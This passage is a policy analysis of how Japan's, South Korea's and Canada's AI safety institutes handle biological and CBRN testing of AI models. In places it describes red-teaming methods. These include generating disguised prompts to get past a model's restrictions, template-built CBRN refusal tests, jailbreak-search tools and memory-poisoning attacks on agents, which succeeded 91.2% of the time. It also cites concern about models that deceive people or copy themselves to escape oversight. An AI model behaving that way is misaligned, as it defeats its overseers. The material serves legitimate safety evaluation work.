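In September 2025, J-AISI released free software to help companies apply the two guides. It wrote the software because turning general advice into test questions takes specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. Anyone can download the source code and test data. In its March 2026 status report, J-AISI calls the software a reference implementation, which other developers can adapt.

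Testing is the step from naming a hazard to measuring it, so the contents of the test data matter. The data follow the guides and so may include some CBRN requests, but the guides would require only that a system refuse these requests or leave out the harmful information. In the status report, J-AISI does not break down the data by hazard or mention any biologist among the people who worked on the tool.

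J-AISI's decision to publish everything also limits which biology tests the software can include. A list of requests that a model should refuse is fairly safe to publish, since the requests don't contain the answers. A capability evaluation also needs the correct answers, so J-AISI would have to keep that material in a private collection. It could still run the questions on the same software, much as the British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, but not its biology questions.

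In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force with about ten AI companies to learn how to improve the tool. The companies compared the software with the problems they faced in their own work. About 100 people attended a public meeting in February 2026. The companies are likely to ask for tests that help them sell reliable products, and they have no obvious reason to ask for a test of whether a model could help to start an epidemic.

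In October 2025, J-AISI published a survey of the harm that AI systems can do to society, a subject the evaluation guide had left for later. J-AISI meant the report as a basis for designing tests around the effects of AI rather than a system's output alone, an approach that could include biological misuse. But because the report is a survey of threats, even a thorough chapter on biological weapons would have described the danger without measuring any model. J-AISI's summary of the report doesn't mention biology, and the guide's CBRN item was the same nine months later.

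The third project, JAI-Trust, is meant to produce Japanese safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. J-AISI brought organisations from across the country into the project in October 2025. Separate groups work on the situations in which people use AI, the content of its answers and possible countermeasures. They spent the rest of the fiscal year, until March 2026, deciding on the design and preparing sample data.

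The content group could decide to cover CBRN, but J-AISI's stated plans are for industry-specific benchmarks and an international standard that originates in Japan. In the status report, J-AISI names neither a biological question set nor any biosecurity specialist involved in writing one. It describes the project only briefly, so some of the sample data might still touch on biology.

### Who could supply the biology

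In March 2026, J-AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff. Its strategy team deals with ministries, companies and foreign partners, while the framework team writes guides. The technology team carries out technical checks, and the security team follows research on AI security and works with counterparts abroad. Two more teams handle international standards and the use of AI in industry. None of the teams' published duties involves biology.

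Other parts of the government have more relevant knowledge. The Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies belong to J-AISI's liaison system. The National Security Secretariat and the National Police Agency take part, as do the ministries of health, agriculture and defence. These bodies are likely to have experts on infectious disease, animal disease and protection against biological weapons. J-AISI could ask them to review a test or lend it a specialist.

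There is no public sign that it has done so. J-AISI describes the conference and the committee as places to discuss policy, and the status report gives no example of a ministry writing biological questions or marking a model's answers. The defence ministry's attendance at a meeting doesn't show that its scientists work on AI. If they do, the expertise belongs to the ministry, not J-AISI.

J-AISI has also signed partnership agreements with five public bodies: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and J-AISI's own host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. RIKEN does a great deal of biological research, so it could provide specialists. But J-AISI describes all five as partners with expertise in AI safety, and none is a public health institute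 or a defence laboratory.

One of J-AISI's working groups with industry covers healthcare, alongside similar groups on robotics, data quality and certification. Its members select uses of AI in healthcare and try out safety evaluations on them. This work is distinct from biosecurity, because people who can judge a medical chatbot's advice may know nothing about weapons.

The way the government set up J-AISI would make hazardous material harder to handle. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains that it has to work under several different information policies and computer environments. It also says its many layers of oversight slow it down. These problems are a nuisance for a public guide, but a set of biological questions and answers would need equally strict protection everywhere it was shared, and a single lax partner could compromise it.

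J-AISI publishes widely, including leaflets, a promotional video and a manual for company executives. Its 22-page status report covers several dozen activities and doesn't mention biology or CBRN. Because J-AISI publishes so much, this omission is fairly good evidence that biology has not been a priority for it. The omission is weaker evidence about the security and defence ministries, which publish much less about their work on AI.

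### The agreement with Anthropic and the planned expansion

On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. J-AISI describes the purpose broadly, as cooperation for a trusted AI ecosystem. In the status report, it does not mention access to models before their release, access to versions without safeguards, or any work on biology.

The agreement could still become important. Anthropic runs its own biological trials and could show J-AISI how it designs them. It could also let J-AISI evaluate the capabilities of a model without safeguards. But J-AISI would need its own questions to do more than check Anthropic's work.

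Five months after signing, J-AISI still described independent testing mainly as a plan. It noted that the British and American institutes were already evaluating models with private companies, and said Japan needed to explore similar cooperation. As part of developing its in-house capabilities, it would start building an environment for third-party evaluation and later use it to evaluate the abuse of frontier AI (the most advanced models). By then J-AISI had taken part in the network's joint tests, but it did not describe itself as regularly testing companies' new models.

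In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a basic plan for AI that called for J-AISI to double its staff immediately, evaluate AI models and study the risks they pose. The longer-term aim is to match the size of the British institute, which J-AISI says has about 200 people.

Recruitment had made little difference by May 2026. J-AISI blames a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, along with restrictions on what it can offer civil servants.

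That explanation suggests that J-AISI is looking for people who know AI. It would need only a few biologists, and they might be easier to find because they would not have to come from the same small pool of AI engineers. A ministry or university could lend it two or three while it searched for engineers. Neither J-AISI's summary of the basic plan nor its list of future work includes such a proposal.

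### Cybersecurity has a head start

J-AISI already has the beginnings of a cybersecurity programme. It has a security team and has published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems and a framework for responding to AI incidents. It commissioned research on how American organisations combine AI governance with cybersecurity. Since February 2025 it has held four meetings on AI security with experts from industry, government and universities, and 11 industry groups have taken part. The National Cybersecurity Office is part of the liaison system.

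Some of this work aims to protect AI systems from hackers, which is different from testing whether a model can help a hacker, though the same specialists can often contribute to both. J-AISI plans to work on cyberattacks and defences that use AI. It intends to collect and assess reports of AI incidents and pass them to the relevant government agencies. It also wants to study the use of AI in power grids and transport, and to help the government investigate deepfakes and copyright infringement.

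There is no comparable team, publication or series of meetings for biology. The phrase "frontier AI abuse" and the cabinet's instruction to study the risks of AI are both broad enough to include it. But if J-AISI hires for the work it has described in detail, most of the new posts will go to engineers, cybersecurity specialists and experts on standards.

An evaluation environment built for cybersecurity could later run biological tests. Much of the software for sending questions and recording answers would be the same, though J-AISI would still need to find biologists.

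## Learning from foreign laboratories versus depending on them: South Korea

Korea AISI's official task covers biological weapons. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, a description of its work, the institute defines which AI risks need to be managed at the national level. Its two examples are a model that could help someone develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without consent.

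J-AISI makes no such commitment in its guidance, which lists CBRN among the outputs that a company's product should withhold. Korea AISI also commits to building the data sets and tools for testing such risks. But it took its examples from "global discussions", so they reflect what other governments were worried about and show little about what Korean staff could already do.

The institute's legal basis is Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, with effect from January 2026. The institute had already opened when the act passed, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, quotes the article in 2025 slides titled *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식*. The article says the science minister "may" run an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain public trust.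 It lists six tasks: defining and analysing risks, policy research, research on evaluation criteria and methods, research on technology and standards, international cooperation, and helping make AI systems safe. None of the tasks mentions weapons, but the aim of protecting life clearly covers them.

International cooperation is therefore a separate task for the institute, and the best-documented part of its CBRN work is two exchanges with American specialists.

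### Livermore, August 2025

From 25 to 28 August 2025, Korea AISI staff attended a workshop in Livermore, California, with support from the US State Department. They worked with two US Department of Energy national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) and Pacific Northwest (PNNL). Both have long experience with weapons and the threats they pose, which Korea AISI, a new institute inside an electronics laboratory, could hardly match by hiring.

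The main subject of the Livermore meeting was the misuse of advanced AI models in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields, according to Korea AISI's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력* (2025). Participants discussed how someone might exploit a large language model in a biological or chemical attack, how to reduce that risk, and evaluation methods and benchmarks. Researchers from the US CAISI and from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, presented recent threats and possible responses.

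In some sessions, participants did red teaming and hacking exercises, which teach a tester more than a lecture can. But Korea AISI mentions these exercises alongside research on translation, and they may have had nothing to do with biology.

The institute's account contains little about what its own staff contributed at Livermore. They stressed that countries need to cooperate against CBRN misuse and presented South Korea as an important partner, but the account mentions no Korean tests, data or results.

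### Pangyo, January 2026

The two sides planned a second workshop in South Korea for 10 to 13 November 2025, but it took place from 26 to 29 January 2026 at the institute's offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) lists 11 American participants, from the State Department, LLNL, PNNL and the US CAISI. About 30 of the institute's researchers attended, probably many more than could have travelled to California.

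The first sessions covered how AI could help weapons spread. Biology got particular attention because participants thought its combination with AI could pose serious risks to global security. Experts from LLNL and PNNL then led sessions on AI in chemical and biological research, using case studies to discuss dual-use work, red teaming and benchmark design. Participants also considered how to make evaluation routine, with common technical standards that would let countries compare results.

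This time Korea AISI had work of its own to present:

- a method for mapping AI risks
- tests of AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where testers can watch an agent use tools without letting it affect outside systems
- automated writing of CBRN-related test prompts
- software for running benchmarks and red teaming on a large scale

The Americans led the sessions on chemistry and biology, while the Koreans presented classification and software. A good computer scientist could build much of what the Koreans presented without knowing any biology. Still, in five months the institute had gone from describing a need for cooperation to showing tools. Some of that work may have begun before Livermore, so we can't credit all of the progress to the American laboratories.

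Other sessions covered uplift, deepfakes and the detection of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Another covered testing in several languages, a subject on which the Koreans had something to teach. A model may behave differently when a user asks the same question in English and in Korean, as Kim Myung-joo explained in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. An American laboratory that tests a question about a pathogen only in English could therefore miss that the model answers it in Korean.

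The visitors and their hosts also went to the Agency for Defense Development, the state body that develops South Korea's military technology, and to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, Korea AISI's parent organisation. The programme included expert discussions of CBRN red teaming and defence-related AI research. A defence research agency is likely to employ people who understand biological weapons, so the visit could be a first step towards a Korean source of expertise. But Korea AISI reports no agreement under which the agency would write questions, mark answers or lend staff.

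### How a program writes test prompts

The prompt generator is the closest thing to Korean biological test material in the public record. Korea AISI has not published its method, but other Korean testers use the same general technique. Asia Economy's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* describes a system that the telecommunications company KT built for sensitive social issues. KT collects topics, fits them into question templates and creates matching images. It then generates disguised versions of the questions meant to get past a model's restrictions. The test has 14,135 samples, and KT has used it on 12 models.

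A CBRN prompt generator could start from short lists of broad hazards, stages of an attack, types of user, styles of wording and languages. A program would combine one entry from each list, and a language model would turn the combination into a natural request. With 4 hazards, 6 stages, 5 types of user, 5 styles and 2 languages, 22 entries would produce 1,200 prompts. Another program would then send the prompts to the model under test and record which ones it refuses. The tester could easily add a language, or replace the whole set if a developer has trained on it.

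The program can't reliably tell which requests are dangerous. Some combinations will make no sense, and others will ask for facts found in school textbooks. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 prompts are harmless. A well-designed model answers those and refuses the other 900, for a refusal rate of 75%. A model that refuses everything scores 100% and looks safer. Someone with the right training has to remove the harmless requests before refusal rates are a useful way to compare the models' safety.

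Templates also repeat their author's mistakes. If the author forgets a stage of an attack, it will be missing from all 1,200 prompts, and generating another 10,000 from the same templates won't add it. A technical term badly translated into Korean could turn a dangerous request into nonsense, and the model's failure to answer could then be mistaken for a refusal.

A biologist spending five minutes on each prompt would need 100 hours to check the full set. Checking a random sample of 120 would take 10 hours and show roughly how many prompts were faulty, but any faulty prompts outside the sample would remain.

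Prompts of this kind are best suited to refusal tests, since a capability evaluation also needs correct answers from an expert. Even companies that specialise in building tests need such help. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that US government specialists helped to set the scope and classify the questions for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with the American centre. Scale published the benchmark 20 months after signing the agreement that led to it.

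Korea AISI has not named any biologist who checks its prompts. The January exchange would have been a good time to ask the American experts for a review, but the institute's report doesn't mention one.

### The risk map

Korea AISI's other contribution at Pangyo is the risk map. In the 2025 slides, Kim describes it as "Korean-style" and says it draws on the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database. Staff classify each risk on six axes. Three cover causes and prevention: who or what is behind the harm, when in the system's life it arises, and what was lacking, such as a policy or a technical safeguard. The other three cover consequences and response: the type of harm, the principle at stake and the ministry responsible.

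On such a map, a biological attack planned with a chatbot would fall under bodily harm caused by a malicious human using a finished system. The ministry axis may be the most useful here, because health, defence and public safety officials could each regard such an attack as another ministry's responsibility, and anyone who fills in the map has to choose one.

An American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), has worked with Korea AISI on the map. The collaboration began in July 2025 with discussions of its main components, according to IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025). In November a Korean delegation presented its progress in Washington and proposed mapping AI risks from a national security perspective. Both sides intended to continue that project. It could easily include biological weapons, though IST does not mention them.

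The relationship with IST looks more equal than the one with the national laboratories. The Koreans designed the map and asked for advice, while IST wanted an allied government to use its ideas. If IST withdrew, Korea AISI would still have the map and people who knew how to revise it.

The map is a planning tool, however. It could help the institute decide whether biological misuse deserves a test and which ministry should receive the result, but somebody else has to write the test. A map can also give a false impression of progress, because a hazard that nobody has measured takes up as much space on it as one that testers have studied for years.

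### Has Korea AISI tested a model for biology?

It has done so at least once, according to its director. At a forum on 17 February 2025, less than three months after the institute opened, Kim said staff had checked the Chinese model DeepSeek for information on biology, chemistry and nuclear physics related to weapons of mass destruction. They "found a significant amount", he said (Asia Economy, *Find Weapons of Mass Destruction and Cyber Hacking Information Easily on DeepSeek*).

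The remark is evidence that the institute looked into the risk, but it shows little else. Kim did not report how many questions the staff asked, how many concerned biology or who judged the answers. He also did not compare the answers with search engine results, so the finding is not evidence of uplift.

The institute could examine DeepSeek without permission from its developers or help from American or other foreign partners because the model was free to download. It would not have the same independence with OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, which outsiders can use only on each company's terms.

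The DeepSeek remark was also an exception to the institute's policy. A month earlier, Kim had said the institute would evaluate various AI services but keep the results confidential, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. He noted that institutes used different criteria and tools, and called for international standards. In the same interview, he described plans to work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao on a system for managing hidden risks. He gave malware, cultural bias and loss of control over advanced AI as examples of danger.

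South Korea published its first full evaluation on 29 December 2025. The science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao, had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Testers used South Korea's own evaluation tools, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). MLex's summary doesn't mention biology or break down the benchmarks by hazard. The benchmarks may have included requests about weapons, but outscoring two older foreign models would not show that Kakao's model was safe on such requests, or that it knew enough biology to be dangerous.

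In June 2026 Korea AISI decided to gradually publish the evaluations it had kept confidential since its launch, including those of foreign and open-source models, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). Two months later, the science ministry counted 42 evaluated models but could point only to the Kakao results as published, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*.

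The ministry defended this record by arguing that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It counted only two from Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none from Japan, Singapore, Canada or France. The British total looks too low, since Money Today itself describes a British report on an OpenAI model's hacking ability.

The ministry did confirm that the 42 evaluations included tests of offensive hacking, but it gave no such detail about biology. In October the institute published results on attacks against AI agents, which are safer to publish than biological results. None of seven models fully resisted the attacks. Attackers who planted false information in an agent's long-term memory succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, according to Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026).

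A reporter who visited the institute that autumn described a wider programme, in which staff test Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*). Apart from the DeepSeek check, no evaluation that covers biology is publicly known, and the institute has published no score for one. It may still have run others, since "national security" could well include CBRN and it would be odd for the institute to develop CBRN prompts and never use them.

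Korea AISI kept most of its results confidential, so its silence is weaker evidence of inactivity than J-AISI's silence. Still, the institute can't be credited with tests that nobody outside it can confirm.

### Testing after release

None of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release. Money Today reported that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for getting models early, and the science ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one. A late warning is least useful for an open model, because a company can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

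By November 2026 Kim described checks before use as one of the institute's main achievements. The institute had taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI, and had evaluated models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models. Such an assessment can happen after a model's public release, so it doesn't contradict the ministry's count. Developers that receive government support might also find it hard to refuse an evaluation before release.

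Kim told 김 that access to unreleased models was still a problem. Companies do not grant it just because the institute wants to test something, he said, and South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules to secure it. He also stressed that the institute supplies evidence but has no power to approve or stop a release, which is up to companies and the government.

### CBRN work since the exchanges

No third exchange has been made public since Korea AISI reported on the Pangyo exchange in February 2026, although the institute promised to keep working closely with the State Department and the American laboratories. It has not published a CBRN data set or test result either.

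In March its staff published a Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks. According to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), in-house experts prepared the text and took care to use technical terms consistently. Kim notes in his slides that the report places CBRN information under malicious use. Translating such a report helps staff follow the foreign literature but doesn't teach them how to run tests.

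In June the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The two will share evaluation methods and benchmarks for "high-risk fields" and exchange technical information on Korean-language testing, Digital Today reported. Neither side named biology. If the work includes biology, Korea AISI could learn from one of the few companies that publish detailed results from biological tests. But a benchmark that OpenAI supplied would be a poor check on OpenAI's own models. When they signed, the two had not yet agreed on specific tasks or a timetable.

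Kim returned to dangerous substances in a lecture on 9 September, citing an American experiment in which AI came up with 40,000 potentially harmful toxic substances in six hours from a public database, according to 연 (2026), in *"몇 명 죽여야 뉴스 나와?"…AI가 답했다, 커지는 'AI 안전' 경고*. The example is from chemistry, and much more is needed to turn a list of possible molecules into a weapon. But it shows that he thinks of AI as a source of new harmful knowledge as well as a guide to existing knowledge. To assess that danger, the institute would need to test design models as well as chatbots.

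Scale AI is another possible partner. In October 2025, Kim said the institute would use a sharp rise in its 2026 funding to expand testing and deepen its partnerships with groups such as Scale (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He also said institutes around the world were turning their attention to malicious uses of AI. Scale has since produced DualChem, but relied on American government specialists to do so.

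### What the institute could do alone

Eight days of meetings can teach researchers how to organise a red team or structure a benchmark, but can't train them as virologists. Whether Korea AISI has kept any biological expertise of its own depends on who works there.

Korea AISI's *Organization* shows three research sections. The policy section handles national security risks and international cooperation, the framework section classifies risks and carries out evaluations, and the third does basic research on AI. None has biology or CBRN in its name. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*, the national security work consists of gathering information on risks, assessing weaknesses that AI causes in national infrastructure and devising countermeasures. The people who follow weapons threats may therefore sit in a different section from those who test models. In a small institute, the two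 groups can easily overcome this separation by talking to each other, and one of them could include a biologist whom the chart doesn't show.

Kim does not expect the institute to employ every specialist it needs or do every safety evaluation itself. In the November interview, he said that evaluating an AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from evaluating one that makes teenagers addicted. He wants specialist companies to take on individual fields, with the institute helping them reach a world-class level.

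This resembles the American centre's use of contractors and could work for biology, but Kim named no company that could do it. Companies that test chatbots for banks and retailers have little reason to hire biosecurity experts unless the government pays them to. Much of South Korea's published testing work concerns local language and society. In *AssurAI*, Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) built data sets for Korean social and cultural risks. Kim (2026) reported in *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* that in August 2026 Kakao tested its small Kanana-2 models for harmful content and bias. These projects could supply skilled testers, but a biology test would need a different set of experts.

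The institute is in a better position on test material, because it has evaluation software, a sandbox for agents and a way to produce CBRN prompts, all of which it could keep using if the Americans left. Kim's slides list the institute's own holdings, along with those of foreign evaluation groups and the international network, as resources for its evaluations. His only example of a benchmark built with foreign partners tests hacking.

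The institute's arrangements for secure handling are still partly at the planning stage. By November 2026 it had asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, with computers and tools that Korean companies could share. The facility's stated purpose is to stop a misbehaving AI from damaging other systems. Isolation would also help protect biological questions and answers, as long as visiting companies could not see them.

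On this evidence, the exchanges passed on methods and contacts, and Korea AISI turned some of the methods into tools. They do not seem to have created reliance in the strict sense, because the institute has no known biological testing programme that would stop if the Americans stopped helping. But it has not shown that it can judge biological answers without outside specialists. If it starts regular CBRN tests with its present staff, it will probably need LLNL, PNNL or the Agency for Defense Development to check them. Using the defence agency would at least keep the expertise within the Korean government.

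South Korea has another reason to build up its own specialists. 김 (2026) reported in September, in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that the country hopes to become a neutral evaluator of AI if the United States and China can't inspect each other's systems. In most fields, South Korea could borrow methods from an ally and still be a credible judge. That would be harder with biological weapons, because the questions and much of the reasoning would have to stay secret. China would have little reason to accept South Korea's verdict on its models if American government laboratories had helped write the test.

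## Funding outside research versus keeping specialists: Canada

Canada launched its CAISI in November 2024. That month, officials at its parent department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), warned that bad actors could use advanced AI to develop bioweapons more easily. The warning appears in ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), written to prepare the minister for questions in Parliament.

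The government put more than half of the institute's first C$50 million into a programme for outside researchers. Grants can produce good research, but the researchers stay at their universities, and the institute can count on their help only while the project lasts.

### The institute's two arms

An office in ISED handles the institute's policy work and foreign partnerships, while two other organisations run the research. One is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that supports research in many fields. The federal government is contributing C$27 million to its programme, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). CIFAR chooses among projects that researchers propose. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that the money also helps Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii in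 Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto) hire staff scientists.

The National Research Council (NRC), a federal research organisation, runs the other arm, which works on projects that the government chooses. At the launch, the government gave cybersecurity and national security as examples of its priorities. This arm had started 13 projects by late 2025. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models only as examples, so one of the 13 could concern biology.

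The CIFAR programme is poorly suited to handling hazardous material. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's work will generally be public and open source. Openness lets other scientists check the results, but biological test questions have to stay private. Many of the grants also last only a year, and a young researcher could spend much of that time waiting for a security clearance.

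University teams could still help by working with harmless substitutes. For example, they might train a model to refuse questions about cake recipes, then study which ways of disguising a question get past the refusal. The method might carry over to biology, but someone with access to real test questions would have to check.

The NRC is better placed to do that, because government scientists can obtain clearances and keep their results secret. The NRC is also due to lead a C$95 million secure computing facility with Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026). ISED does not connect the facility with the AI safety institute.

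### The 24 funded projects

CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026. None concerns biology or weapons, and only one concerns chemistry.

| Announced | Projects | Funding | Main subjects | Nearest to biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 each for one year | Misinformation, trustworthy language models, safety in practical uses | Safety of automated chemistry laboratories |
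| November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 each over two years | Fake evidence in court, bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin | None |
| February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 each for one year | Alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) | Estimating the risk of very rare failures |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1 million in total | Persuasion, misinformation, Indigenous governance, certification | None |

The chemistry project belongs to Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto, who works on "self-driving" laboratories, where AI and robots carry out experiments. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes three safeguards: a recorder like an aircraft's black box, several AI agents that monitor the work, and a digital copy of the laboratory that tracks conditions inside it. The stated aim is to make these laboratories safe to run, and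 CIFAR does not present the project as work on weapons. The recorder might still help investigators determine whether someone had used a laboratory to make something dangerous. That could matter in biology too, because robots can replace some of the hands-on skill that a beginner lacks.

Gauthier Gidel of Mila is building a program that automatically searches for ways around a language model's safeguards. The project is not specifically about biology, but a government tester could use the program to find out whether a chatbot would keep refusing biological requests.

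Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, including successful jailbreaks (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 harmful requests. A tester who sends 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and would need to send about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. Better statistical methods could reduce that number, but the tester would still have to judge which answers were dangerous.

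The titles can mislead in the other direction. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes one of the March 2026 projects as testing "red-team" safeguards meant to stop AI from manipulating public consultations.

Lack of money probably doesn't explain the absence of biology. The four rounds come to about C$4.1 million, or roughly 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million. Perhaps nobody proposed a project on biological misuse, but this is hard to confirm because CIFAR announces only successful applications. A weakness of relying on grants is that a subject can go unstudied without anyone deciding to leave it out. The programme's research council might notice such a gap, but Lowey reports that its members come from the three AI institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, a list that includes no public health or defence agencies.

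### Priorities since the launch

When the programme began, CIFAR emphasised AI-generated disinformation, privacy, and the safe use of AI in fields such as health care. A senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not yet decided which risks the institute would test for, or whether it would try to test models before release.

In early 2025 the programme's co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, said they would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility of a superhuman AI wiping out humanity. Biological misuse doesn't fit well into either category, because it could kill a great many people but requires only a capable chatbot or design model and a person who wants to do harm.

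The programme moved further from laboratory science in October 2025, when CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. This call resulted in the eight awards of March 2026. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) listed the programme's aims as tackling bias, disinformation, cyberattacks, unreliable information and the loss of human control over AI. The programme had therefore taken up some of the severe risks, but still not biological ones.

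The Canadian AI Safety Institute's website is no more specific. It mentions impersonation, fraud and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The institute published its first blog post in July 2026, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million, doubling its original funding. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparency evaluations" of AI models. Tracking new risks could well include biology, though ISED does not mention it.

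In September, Canada and Germany announced a larger sum for outside work, up to C$300 million for safe AI development by Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who founded Mila, wants to build a new kind of AI that is trustworthy by design. If he succeeds, the system might be harder to misuse, but the institute would still need its own specialists to check that.

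### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and the risks it poses. The British government commissioned it in 2023, and 96 researchers and officials contributed to the first full edition, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*. That edition warned that models with better reasoning might help people develop diseases. CIFAR named the report as the "initial roadmap" for its programme's priorities, so the roadmap included biological misuse from the start.

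Bengio's team treats the danger of biological misuse as serious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but does not settle how large it is. AI systems can give detailed laboratory instructions and help people fix failed experiments. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners. The team doesn't treat this as proof that an attack has become much more likely, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and do the practical work. The report's sources cover both sides of the dispute over the size of the risk, including books on tacit knowledge and past weapons programmes, as well as Pannu and colleagues' argument for putting pandemics first.

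The team is also concerned about biological design models. It cites a survey that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Most of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. AI agents can now operate some of these tools for a user. These findings would have been a good reason for CIFAR to fund research on safeguards for design models. Such research can often use harmless proteins or viruses that infect only bacteria.

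Britain's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat with help from staff at Mila, and experts from many countries wrote and reviewed the text. Canada contributed part of the organisation and the chair, a respected scientist who works there. Neither he nor the people who drafted the biology section work for Canada's CAISI.

The report is also a review of published evidence. It can describe what other people's tests found, but it does not include the secret questions used in them. Anyone can download it, and Korea AISI has translated an edition, so Canada gains little from it that other countries don't.

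### Where the government's biologists work

The Canadian government has the specialists that its AI safety institute appears to lack. The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, where scientists work with Ebola and other dangerous viruses. The agency also controls who may handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, so it knows how to vet people. At Suffield in Alberta, scientists from Defence Research and Development Canada study protection against chemical and biological weapons. The NRC employs biologists who develop vaccines and other biological medicines.

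Of these three bodies, only the NRC has a documented link to the institute. The link covers AI projects, and there is no public sign that the NRC's biologists take part. ISED's 2024 and 2025 briefing notes on the institute mention neither the public health agency nor the defence laboratories. Their absence is weak evidence that they have no contact with the institute, because a minister's briefing may omit informal or secret advice.

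The NRC's biologists would be the easiest to borrow because they already work for the organisation that runs the institute's government projects. They know how to grow cells and handle viruses for medical purposes, so they could recognise bad laboratory advice. The Suffield scientists are more likely to have the different knowledge needed to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. An arrangement with both would cost little compared with the institute's new C$50 million.

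A government panel, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, also advises the institute on its research priorities. Bengio chairs this panel too, and its ten members come from computer science, engineering and research strategy, according to GovConExec, a trade news site. They could recommend work on biology, but someone outside the group would probably have to do it.

### Agreements with Britain and Cohere

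Canada and Britain agreed to cooperate in May 2024, six months before Canada's institute opened. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments promised to share testing expertise and computing power and to make it easier for staff to work at each other's institutes. In July 2025 they signed a C$1 million partnership on alignment, which was also the field of the four grants announced in February 2026.

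Canada and the United Kingdom renewed the agreement on 13 October 2026. According to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), it combines Canada's strengths in AI research with Britain's expertise in testing. In biology, that division would leave the specialist work in London. The two governments also said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They had promised to arrange exchanges more than two years earlier, so progress seems to have been slow.

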